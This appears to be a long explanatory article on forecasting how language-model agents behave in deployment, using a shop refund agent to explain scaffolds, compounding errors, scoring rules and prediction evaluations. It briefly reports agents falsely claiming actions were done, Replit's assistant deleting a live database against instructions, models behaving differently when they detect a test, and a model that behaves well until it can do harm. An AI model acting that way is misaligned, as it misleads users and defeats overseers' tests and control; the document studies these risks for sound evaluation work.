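# Forecasting how language-model agents behave in real-world use

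## Agents, scaffolds and deployments

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, such as Claude or GPT, to choose actions and then carries them out. Shops use agents to answer customers, and software companies use them to write and test code. Forecasting an agent's behaviour means predicting, before it is deployed, how often it will do a particular thing, such as finish the job or delete a file it should have left alone. Developers need these forecasts to decide whether to release an agent, and businesses need them to decide how much authority to give it.

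A trained language model (the *model*, from here on) takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, and when it "calls" a tool it only outputs a request that other software has to carry out. That software is the *scaffold*, which supplies the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop in which the model acts. Many engineers call it a "harness", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines scaffolding more loosely, as additional software that helps AI models and systems perform certain tasks. An *agent* is a model together with its scaffold, taking actions over several steps. Anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating both parts at once, as Anthropic's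 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for its support chat, with rules like those in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents in a mock shop with a database of orders. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the mock shop's policy. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode. Before it changes anything in the database, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes from the customer. It may make only one tool call at a time, and it should transfer a customer to a human only when the request is outside its powers.

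A customer writes that her kettle leaks and she wants a refund. The scaffold assembles one text and sends it to the model. The text contains the shop's standing instructions (the *system prompt*, which includes the returns policy), a description of each tool, and her message. The model returns a sentence asking for her email address, and the scaffold posts the sentence in the chat.

The customer gives the address. Because the model keeps no record of earlier calls, the scaffold resends the whole conversation with her reply added at the end. The model then produces a structured request to search the customer records for that address. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result to the text. The shop's database, like the customer, is part of the outside world, and neither the model nor the scaffold determines its contents. Another round returns the order, which is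 for one $48 kettle delivered 26 days ago, with a returns limit of 30 days.

The model now drafts a message offering to put $48 back on her card and asking her to confirm. She answers, "ok how long does that take?"

Her reply may or may not mean yes, so the model's next output might be a request to issue the refund or a second question asking her to confirm properly. A busy human clerk would probably issue the refund. A model can do either, even on the same text, because it usually picks its words partly at random. If it requests the refund, the scaffold passes the request to the payment service, which may confirm it or time out. After a timeout, an agent that simply tries again could pay her twice. In this example, the service confirms, the model writes that the money is on its way, and the scaffold ends the loop.

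A *run* is one attempt like this from start to finish, and its *trajectory* is the whole sequence of messages, tool calls and results. An agent may tell the customer something that doesn't match what it has done. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may hold no reservation. In the kettle example, the final database is correct, but the agent broke a rule by skipping the confirmation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent can still pass τ-bench, which compares the final database with the correct one and checks the replies for required information. Counting unconfirmed refunds requires a *grader* (the person, program or model that decides whether a trajectory shows the behaviour) that also reads the conversation.

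τ-bench is a test. *Deployment* means use by real users or on real systems, and the difference is larger than it may look. The customers in τ-bench are language models following hidden instructions, which the builders rewrote until they believed each one allowed a single correct outcome. Even then they did not fully succeed: *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that after revision the original still contains some tasks that are unsolvable or lack a fixed right answer. Real customers arrive with no script at all.

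### Three common scaffolds

The refund agent runs on a reason-and-act loop, usually called ReAct after the method introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought, then an action, the scaffold returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. A thought ("the order is inside the 30 days, so I should offer a refund") changes nothing outside the conversation, but the model reads it on the next round, so it can change what the agent does. The original version let the model look things up in Wikipedia. A scaffold's label is a poor guide to what happens inside it. The ReAct scaffold in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) allowed up to five rounds and three small local tools, and called the model again only if it had used a tool. Only 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with tool-call data contained a tool call, so most runs went round the loop once.

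Other scaffolds use several agents. Often a main agent hands a subtask to a sub-agent, which has its own model and scaffold and returns only a result. Some scaffolds add a critic. In Gringras's version, a model wrote an answer, and the same model then reviewed it under a different system prompt that told it to look for unsafe, biased or false content. The first agent could then revise its answer once. In the shop example, a critic might catch the missing confirmation, but only if the scaffold shows it the conversation as well as the proposed refund.

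In map-reduce delegation, a first call to the model breaks a request into sub-questions, each worker answers one, and a final call (the reducer) combines the answers. In Gringras's version, each worker sees only its own sub-question, while the reducer also sees the original request. One worker might decide whether 26 days falls inside the returns limit, and another whether leaks count as a defect, without either seeing the customer's ambiguous "ok". Splitting can also change the question, since the workers mostly didn't receive the answer options when the original was multiple-choice.

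These arrangements all use the same model but make different agents. A *configuration* is one exact combination of model, scaffold, system prompt, tools and permissions. Small changes to a configuration can greatly change how the agent behaves. In τ-bench, the tools enforce some of the rules, for instance by returning an error for a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, and leave others to the agent. If the shop changed its refund tool to run only after the customer pressed a "confirm" button, unconfirmed refunds would stop without any change to the model. Gringras found that scaffold effects varied between models, and concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

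### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

An agent's *capability* is what it can do when it tries, and its *propensity* is how often it does a given thing when it could do otherwise. The refund agent has the capability to ask for a clear yes, since it can write the sentence. Its propensity to ask is how often it does so, for example when the customer sounds impatient.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction between ability and propensity mathematically. In a standard model of testing, the chance of success at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising S-curve by a falling one, so success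 is likely only when the tendency is neither too weak nor too strong. For example, an agent that never asks for confirmation issues refunds nobody agreed to, and one that asks four times drives customers away. Ability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. The evidence comes from easy multiple-choice questions and from models that the researchers had deliberately pushed towards one trait or its opposite, so it supports the method more than it supports any forecast about a working agent.

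Capability scores can mislead a buyer, because an agent can be skilled at managing databases and still delete one against instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Replit's coding assistant did this to a live database.

Propensities are also hard to test because a model may recognize that it is in a test and not in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, has become more common. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can distort a measured propensity in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it detects that simulated actions have no consequences.

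### Why many steps make forecasting harder

The kettle example involved a handful of steps, but a coding agent may take hundreds, and small risks add up. If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The other 63% of runs contain at least one error, and they end badly if the agent never repairs its errors.

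In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give a general formula in which an agent with accuracy p at each step can complete roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. At 99% accuracy, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693.

The forecast depends heavily on the risk per step, which is hard to measure. The 63% falls to 39% if the true risk per step is 0.5%, and rises to 87% if it is 2%. Telling those two risks apart takes hundreds of graded steps. The calculation also depends on the two conditions, and neither is safe to assume.

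An agent's errors may not be independent of one another. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so one mistake made the next more likely. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a related problem in two open reasoning models. Zhao gave them the same opening steps, once as part of a short task and once as part of a task twice as long. In all four experiments the models did the shared steps less accurately, on average, in the longer task. Both studies used artificial exercises that are very different from a support chat, but they are reason enough to doubt that an error rate from a short test will hold in a long run.

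An average also hides differences in risk between tasks. If half of all requests carry a 2% risk at each step and the other half carry none, the average risk is still 1%, but only 43% of 100-step runs will contain a wrong turn. Real data show similar clustering. Zhao cites a count of repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. In 83% of the sets of runs on the same task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independence would predict about 60%.

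In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task, which would give the agent a half-life like that of a radioactive atom. By February 2026, new curve fits had persuaded him that the risk falls as a task proceeds, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Zhao then showed that the curves are not enough to establish whether the risk falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

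The other condition is repair, and agents do sometimes repair their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent that mistakenly typed an airport code into a browser's address bar, noticed one step later, and reopened the airline's page to resume its search. How often this happens depends on the model. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) took 191 trajectories in which a tool call had just failed and had two models choose the next action. A model with extra training on multi-step tasks corrected the error 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the same model before that training. If those rates applied to every mistake in the earlier calculation, the 63% would fall to about 44% with the extra training and 52% without it.

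They probably don't apply to every wrong turn. A failed tool call usually produces an error message, but an unconfirmed refund produces none. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an annotated set of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later, by which time a good deal of work may depend on the error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding a "useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It forecasts that runs will split between those that go fine and those that derail badly, with a trigger that nobody can yet reliably predict. The 63% is a starting estimate, and the true figure for a given agent could be well above or below it.

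### The question as a conditional forecast

A forecast of an agent's behaviour makes sense only for a particular configuration and group of users. The forecast is a *rate*, the share of runs or conversations in which a specific behaviour occurs. For example, the shop could forecast the share of next April's refund conversations in which an agent with a particular model, system prompt and set of tools will issue a refund before the customer has explicitly agreed.

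How often an agent does something in deployment depends on how often each kind of situation comes up and how often the agent does it in that situation. The forecast multiplies these two rates for each kind of situation and adds up the results. Suppose 5% of customers reply ambiguously, the agent wrongly goes ahead in 40% of those cases, and it makes no other errors. Its error rate is then 2%. If a sale in April brings hurried shoppers and 15% of them reply ambiguously, the error rate rises to 6%, even though the agent still goes ahead in 40% of ambiguous cases.

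## What counts as a successful forecast, and how one can fail

A forecast of an agent's behaviour can have several targets, and some are much easier to predict than others. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a range from a single user's query to the course of the whole field. For a business about to change the model inside its agent, four targets matter most. The easiest is direction, meaning whether a behaviour will become more or less common than with the old model. The rate is harder, because the forecaster must also predict the size of the change. The outcome of one run is harder still, because it depends partly on chance. The hardest target is a kind of behaviour nobody has thought of, because a forecaster can't put a number on it.

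### Scoring a direction and a rate

Suppose the shop's old agent issued unconfirmed refunds in 4% of refund conversations. Before the shop switches to a new model, an engineer forecasts that the rate will be 2%. In its first month, the new agent handles 1,000 refund conversations and issues unconfirmed refunds in 25 of them, or 2.5%.

*Directional accuracy* is the share of behaviours for which the forecaster correctly predicted a rise or fall. The engineer got the direction right here, but a forecast of 3.9% would have scored the same, because the measure ignores the size of the change. It also counts changes so small that chance could have reversed their direction. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts the behaviour of OpenAI's chat models, gives separate figures for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor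 of at least 1.5.

*Multiplicative error* is the larger of the forecast and realised rates divided by the smaller, here 2.5/2 = 1.25. A ratio suits rare behaviours. If a company forecasts 1 case in 100,000 conversations and the realised rate is 20 in 100,000, the forecast is off by only 0.019 percentage points, but over a million conversations the company gets 200 cases instead of the 10 it planned for. The ratio can't be calculated when one of the counts is zero. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a case to the count and one conversation to the total, so that no cases in 1,000 conversations becomes a rate of about 0.05%.

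Neither score depends on how much evidence there is. The *log-likelihood* does, because it measures how probable the observed count would be if the forecast were right. For K cases in N conversations and a forecast rate p, the loss is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. The engineer's forecast of 2% has a loss of 117.5, and a forecast of 4% would have had 120.3. The gap of 2.8 means that 25 cases in 1,000 were about 16 times as probable at a rate of 2% as at 4%. Ten times as many conversations with the same rates would make the gap ten times as wide.

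Averaging log-likelihood over many behaviours has a drawback, because the common ones dominate. Forecasting 2% for a behaviour that occurs at 2.5% adds about 0.0006 to the loss per conversation. Forecasting 1 in 100,000 for one that occurs at 20 in 100,000 adds about 0.0004, so a twentyfold miss adds less to the loss than a miss of 25%. Williams and colleagues use log-likelihood for their formal tests and multiplicative error to describe their results, and the two measures can rank two forecasters differently.

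### Scoring single runs

For each run, the forecaster gives a probability and the outcome is 1 or 0. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the two across runs, and lower is better.

Suppose an agent handles 20 support chats and succeeds in nine of the ten simple ones and five of the ten complicated ones, or 70% overall. Ana had given every chat a 70% chance of success, while Ben had given each simple chat 90% and each complicated one 50%. Both forecasters are perfectly *calibrated*, since their probabilities match how often the agent succeeded. Only Ben's forecasts show *discrimination*, the ability to tell chats that will succeed from chats that will fail. His Brier score is therefore better, at 0.17 compared with Ana's 0.21.

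*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives a standard method, worked out by the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973, for splitting the score into three parts. The score equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, plus a term for the uncertainty of the outcomes. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Ana earns no credit and stays at 0.21, while Ben earns a credit of 0.04. In this sense, a forecast is useful only when the credit is larger than the penalty. To measure discrimination alone, Rabanser and colleagues take every pair of one success and one failure and count how often the success had the higher stated probability.

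If the true odds were 90% and 50%, even a forecaster who knew them could not expect to score below 0.17, because the outcome of a single run is partly random. In *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of forecasting, a second program estimates whether a language model will answer a question correctly, without seeing the model's answer.

The Brier score and the log-likelihood are both *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Absolute error is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that success has a 70% chance expects an average absolute error of 0.42 after saying 70% and only 0.30 after saying 100%. With the Brier score, where lower is also better, the same person expects 0.21 after saying 70% and 0.30 after saying 100%. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and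 forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Anyone comparing forecasters should therefore choose the score before seeing the results.

### The forecast to beat

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, reports that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Finley did have some ability, since he predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and the constant "no" would have predicted none. Accuracy is a poor score for rare events because it hides this ability. Most of the misbehaviour that worries developers is rare, so a forecaster who says "the agent won't do it" before every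 run will nearly always be right.

Meteorologists call a forecast's improvement over a simple reference forecast its *skill*. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather scientists, lists three common references: random chance, the long-run average, and "persistence", the assumption that nothing will change. For agents, persistence means forecasting that a new model will show each behavior as often as the previous model did.

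Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the usual formula for a skill score:

(forecast's score − reference's score) / (perfect score − reference's score).

Ben's skill relative to Ana's constant 70% is (0.17 − 0.21)/(0 − 0.21), or about 0.19. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Gneiting and Raftery note that this ratio is generally not proper, although for the Brier score the gain from reporting probabilities one doesn't believe becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

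A forecast of a new agent has to beat "no change since the last model" because the company can already get that forecast from its own logs. A forecast with a typical multiplicative error of 1.3 fails this test if copying last month's rates gives 1.2. The baseline is hard to beat because successive models often behave alike. OpenAI's forecasts for one model beat it on 11 of 20 behaviours but not on average. The working group's example of an accurate forecast with little value is clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

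A fair comparison scores forecasts on the full set of behaviours as well as on those that changed a lot. Developers most need to hear about the large changes, but scoring only those puts the "no change" baseline at a disadvantage. If the list includes only changes of 1.5 times or more, the baseline is off by a factor of at least 1.5 on every item, and nobody knew before release which items would be on the list.

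### Scoring what nobody listed

Neither the "no change" forecast nor the scores above cover unlisted behaviours. For these, Williams and colleagues made a testable claim that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate above 2.86 cases per 100,000. They chose this threshold for a sample of about 700,000 items from deployment. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The claim stands if an audit finds no new kind with ten or more cases.

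The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds of behaviour and that the auditor notices any kind that appears ten times. The second assumption is weaker, because an auditor may read ten examples of something strange without seeing that they belong together. The calculation also does not account for severity. A behaviour below the threshold could still occur 28 times in a million conversations, which may be too often if each case empties a customer's account.

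### Prediction evaluations

A good score means little if the forecaster has already seen the answers. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan (2024) proposed a procedure he calls a prediction evaluation. In his main example, risky models need a regulator's approval before release. The developer submits a model with the results of its own tests. The regulator then builds new tests of the same category of task, with a wider variety of inputs, and describes them to the developer in detail. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each new test, working in a monitored setting where it can't run them. The regulator compares these predictions with what the model does.

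A developer that does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release. Chan puts chance at about 50% for yes-or-no questions, which is right only if the model passes about half the tests. If it passes 90% of them, a developer can score 90% by always answering yes, much as Finley's critic could score well by always answering no. Chan also suggests a better standard, which is to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

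The regulator might restrict the forecaster by giving only a general description of the tests, describing some of them and keeping the rest secret, or handing over fewer of the initial results. It might also limit the developer's time, computing power or access to the model. Restrictions that are too tight would make good predictions impossible even for a model that people understand well, and Chan leaves open how tight they should be. For agents, he suggests varying the tools between the initial tests and the new ones, since users may connect an agent to tools that its developer never tried.

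A developer who underestimates a model's dangerous capabilities may release something harmful, while one who overestimates them mostly loses time and money. Chan therefore considers penalising underestimates more heavily, but sees that developers would respond by exaggerating the risk. Suppose a regulator uses the Brier score but multiplies the penalty by five whenever the harmful outcome occurs. A developer who believes the chance of harm is 10% would then get the best expected score by reporting 36%.

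Chan proposes grading the developer's reasoning as well as the number, and penalising anyone who consistently overestimates. A simpler remedy is to score forecasts with a proper scoring rule and account for the unequal consequences of over- and underestimating risk in the release decision, for example by refusing release at a 5% chance of serious harm. The weather scientists allow deliberate overforecasting when failing to warn would have serious consequences, as with fog at airports. That makes sense for a yes-or-no warning, but an airport that receives an honest probability can weigh the consequences itself.

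Chan also raises an objection to his own proposal. A developer who is unsure whether its tests carry over could run a wider range of tests and skip the predictions. If the model does well on those too, the developer may be justified in trusting it, even if some results were surprising. This is a strong argument when tests are easy to run. But no set of tests can cover every situation, and a developer who was wrong about a third of the new tests should expect to be surprised by how the model behaves with customers too. Writing down a guess before each test also takes little effort, and Chan recommends that developers start by doing this internally. He also worries that nearly everyone may predict equally badly, which would leave little reason to score developers individually.

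A year earlier, Evan Hubinger had doubted in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that prediction would work as a test of understanding, because a developer could predict a model's behavior without any insight by training a similar model and watching what it does. This hardly matters for the shop, since a forecast from a similar model is as useful as one from a theory. Hubinger's other doubt, that skill at predicting tasks people can test may not carry over to the cases that matter most, is harder to answer. One such case is a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm, and good forecasts of refund errors would be weak evidence that anyone could predict it.

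### The deployed rate as a sum

Chan distinguishes between knowing which conditions a model will meet and knowing how it will behave in them, and his proposal deals only with its behaviour. A forecast of a deployed rate needs both, as the example of ambiguous replies showed. If w is a situation's share of use and r the rate in it, then

deployed rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …,

with one term for every situation and shares that add up to 1.

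Suppose the shop now worries that the agent will tell a customer a refund has gone through when it hasn't. In ordinary tasks, which make up 95% of use, this happens 0.1% of the time. In the other 5%, the payment tool is broken and the rate is 4%. The table shows the resulting forecast and what happens to it if broken tools become more common, and if a new scaffold also doubles the rate in broken-tool tasks.

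| | Ordinary tasks | Broken-tool tasks | Deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 95% × 0.1% = 0.095% | 5% × 4% = 0.200% | 0.295% |
| More broken tools | 85% × 0.1% = 0.085% | 15% × 4% = 0.600% | 0.685% |
| More broken tools and a new scaffold | 85% × 0.1% = 0.085% | 15% × 8% = 1.200% | 1.285% |

The final rate is 4.4 times the forecast, although nothing changed in ordinary tasks. Even in the original forecast, broken tools account for 5% of use but 68% of the false reports. A test with only ordinary tasks would have put the rate at 0.1%, about a third of the true figure.

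Software engineers have used this kind of sum for decades, and they call the set of shares an *operational profile*. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the sum to language models and concludes that the same model can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. A count of known faults is a poor guide to reliability because it ignores the shares. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Tests designed to provoke failures are good at finding faults, but developers also need the shares to estimate how often users will meet those faults.

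### Where the errors come from

A forecaster can get the shares or the rates wrong, leave out a term, or misjudge the resulting total. In practice, this gives seven kinds of error.

A *wrong mix of situations* turns 0.295% into 0.685% in the example, a 2.3-fold error, even though the forecaster knew exactly how the agent behaves with working and broken tools. The mix is often little more than a guess. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) bases its weights on the sizes of public test sets and assumes that users of the method will supply realistic ones.

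Logs of past use help if they are long enough. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) replaces each share with a range that narrows as the log grows. If a situation appears m times in M logged conversations, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s sets the weight of the starting assumptions. With s = 2 and a broken tool in one of 20 conversations, the share ranges from 4.5% to 13.6%, and the shop's forecast from 0.28% to 0.63%. With a broken tool in 100 of 2,000 conversations, the forecast ranges only from 0.295% to 0.299%. Even a long log describes only the past, though, and the payment service may fail more often in April.

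An *unfaithful environment* distorts the measured rates, even when the test has the right situations in the right proportions. In the shop's test, a broken payment tool might immediately return a clear error message. In real use, the broken tool might hang for a minute and return nothing, leaving the agent to guess whether the money has moved. The measured 4% would then describe a situation that customers never encounter. Evaluation awareness causes the same kind of error.

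Once a model is in use, Williams and colleagues separate error caused by the test environment from error caused by a wrong mix of conversations. They take conversations from the new model's deployment, have the model answer them again in the test environment, and compare the rates in the two settings. Because the requests are the same, a gap points to the environment. They then compare the test rate on these conversations with the model's test rate on the older conversations used for the original forecast. A gap there points to the mix.

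The new scaffold in the table is an example of a *wrong account of the agent's response*. Nobody had tested the new configuration, so the forecaster had to reason about what the agent would do, and wrongly assumed that the 4% would still hold. It became 8%. This error alone would have changed 0.295% to 0.495%. Together with the wrong mix, it gives 1.285%.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose tasks with broken tools rise to 15% of use, but the new scaffold cuts the rate in those tasks from 4% to 1.4%. The deployed rate is then 0.085% + 0.21% = 0.295%, exactly as forecast. The multiplicative error is 1, meaning no error, even though the forecaster was badly wrong about both the mix of tasks and the agent's behavior. One accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a method works, and it is better to check the forecast for each situation separately where the data allow.

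*Chance in small samples* can make a good forecast look bad. If the true rate is 0.295%, the shop should expect about three false reports in 1,000 conversations, but it will often see one or six. Even a perfect forecast would look wrong by a factor of two or more in over a quarter of such samples. The same problem affects the tests used to make a forecast. A shop that sees no false reports in 1,000 test conversations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%.

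These figures assume that the conversations are independent, but often they aren't. If the payment service fails for one afternoon, 50 false reports may all come from that failure. Tunctürk and colleagues tested three models that read hazard warnings from a chemicals regulator's web pages. They asked each model about nine chemicals, ten times each, and got 267 usable answers. But a model that misreads a page once tends to misread it again, so they put the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267. When they counted chemicals instead of answers, they could no longer tell whether a majority vote of the three models was better or worse than the best model alone.

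A *faulty grader* does the most damage when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of false refund reports and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest conversations. If the true rate is 0.295%, the grader flags 0.76% of conversations, and most of them are false alarms. If the shop uses the same grader before and after release, its mistakes affect both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so the forecast may look excellent. The mistakes also make changes look smaller. If the true rate rises to 0.685%, the grader's figure rises only to 1.11%, so a 2.3-fold increase looks like less than a 1.5-fold one.

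Faulty answer keys distort scores for single runs too. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier research had found errors in them. If the key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says it is confident will look overconfident. Calibration scores improved noticeably on the remaining 26 tasks. Weather scientists usually ignore errors in their observations, and the working group accepts this when those errors are much smaller than the forecast's own. Few graders are accurate enough to meet that condition for a behaviour that occurs three times in a thousand conversations.

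A *missing category* can be a situation or a behaviour. Suppose 1% of customers write in a language that the shop never tested, and the agent makes false refund reports to 30% of them. This missing situation adds 0.3 percentage points to the deployed rate and doubles it. The shop will see that its total is wrong. A missing behaviour, however, doesn't affect the total. If the agent starts telling customers that a competitor has gone bankrupt, and no grader looks for this, every forecast on the shop's list can still be accurate.

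Finally, *a forecast can change the outcome* because people act on it. Suppose the shop reads that false reports will reach 1.285%, has its engineers make the scaffold check the payment record before the agent replies, and ends up with 0.1%. The forecast fails badly on all the scores above, but it helped the shop prevent false reports. A forecast can also raise the rate. If staff hear that the agent is unreliable and take over all the easy chats, the agent is left with the hard ones and its rate goes up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such effects, describes this as a distribution shift caused by the prediction.

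According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem made economic forecasting invalid. Later economists showed that an accurate forecast can still exist, provided the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose the shop assigns more staff to check refunds when the forecast is higher, so that the realised rate is 1.2% minus half the forecast. A forecast of 1.2% then produces a rate of 0.6%, half the forecast, but a forecast of 0.8% produces a rate of 0.8% and is therefore accurate.

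The accurate forecast may not be the best one to publish. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently in such settings, but warns that these are not always desirable. In the shop's case, the false forecast of 1.2% leads to fewer false reports than the true one of 0.8%, though the staff would presumably stop believing the forecasts after a few months. It is more honest to state what the forecast assumes, for example "1.285% if we change nothing". The shop can then check the forecast by keeping the old arrangement for a small random share of customers, if it accepts that some of them will be told about refunds that never arrive.

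## Theories of what the agent is, and what they predict

The sum in the previous section needs a rate for every situation, but tests supply rates only for the situations tested. For the others, a forecaster has to reason from a *theory of behaviour*, an idea of what kind of thing the agent is. The three theories in common use treat the agent as a rational holder of goals and beliefs, as a character that a language model plays, or as a machine that behaves as an engineer would expect from its construction and training.

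One case shows how the theories differ. The refund agent has asked the payment service to send the customer $48, but the service doesn't respond. After a minute, the scaffold times out and calls the model again. Meanwhile, the customer has written, "is it done?" The agent could look up the payment record, resend the request and risk paying twice, or tell her that the money is on its way.

### Goals and beliefs

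The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for a method people routinely use to predict one another. The observer assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe given the information it has received and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Anyone who sees two children pulling at a toy and concludes that both want it has taken the intentional stance. Dennett applied it even to thermostats. In his view, having beliefs means being a system whose behavior can be reliably predicted this way, so a forecaster can use the method on software without first settling whether software has a mind.

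In the kettle case, the text from the scaffold contains a request and no answer, so the agent should be unsure whether the payment went through. The system prompt gives it the goals of helping customers and following the shop's rules. Looking up the record takes one tool call and avoids both a double payment and a false statement. The theory therefore predicts that an agent with a lookup tool will use it, and that false reports will be close to zero. Frequent false reports would count against this prediction, as would choices that change with details irrelevant to the agent's goals. So would failures that grow less consistent as tasks get longer, which some experiments with repeated runs have found.

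A common objection is that attributing goals to an agent can explain its past behavior without predicting what it will do next. Suppose the shop has logs of 10,000 conversations in which the payment service worked. An agent that aims to tell the truth and an agent that aims to leave customers happy would both have written "your refund is on its way" in every one. The two agents would reply differently only when the service hangs, and whatever the shop's agent does then, an observer can name a goal that explains it.

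The usual reply is that a forecaster can write the goal down beforehand and reject it if it predicts behaviour wrongly in new situations. This makes the intentional stance testable, but it gives no reason to expect the goal to predict behaviour in those situations. For such a reason, the forecaster needs another theory that explains what produces the behaviour, such as an account of how the developer trained the model.

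Experiments can at least distinguish between goals that look alike in the logs. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, count a model as intending an outcome if it changes its response once that outcome is guaranteed. In their example, a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 advises calling an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is already coming, GPT-4 suggests aspirin, so by this definition it intended the call. The shop could run the same test by telling its agent that the customer has already left the chat satisfied and asking it only to log the status of the refund. If the agent now writes "unconfirmed", its earlier false reports were probably meant to satisfy her.

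On multiple-choice questions of this kind, the largest models had nearly perfect scores for intending to help. When the questions offered unethical means to a goal, the Claude models and the Llama models without chat training scored near 25%, the score expected from guessing at random. Those scores showed no consistent intention that could be used to forecast behavior.

### Strategic choice

Game theory is a quantitative version of the intentional stance. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player more points whatever the other does, so the textbook forecast for a single game is that a rational player defects.

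Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, collected over 200,000 decisions from seven leading models in games of cooperation, competition and coordination. Controlled experiments showed that some models that had seemed to favour copies of themselves were responding to how closely the other player's choices were likely to match their own. They cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy.

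Cooperating can be defended as rational, though the textbook forecast doesn't predict it. If the other player makes the same choice as the model with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q on average and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is worth more when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should reason this way, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. A forecaster who assumes the model is rational therefore also has to decide which decision theory it follows.

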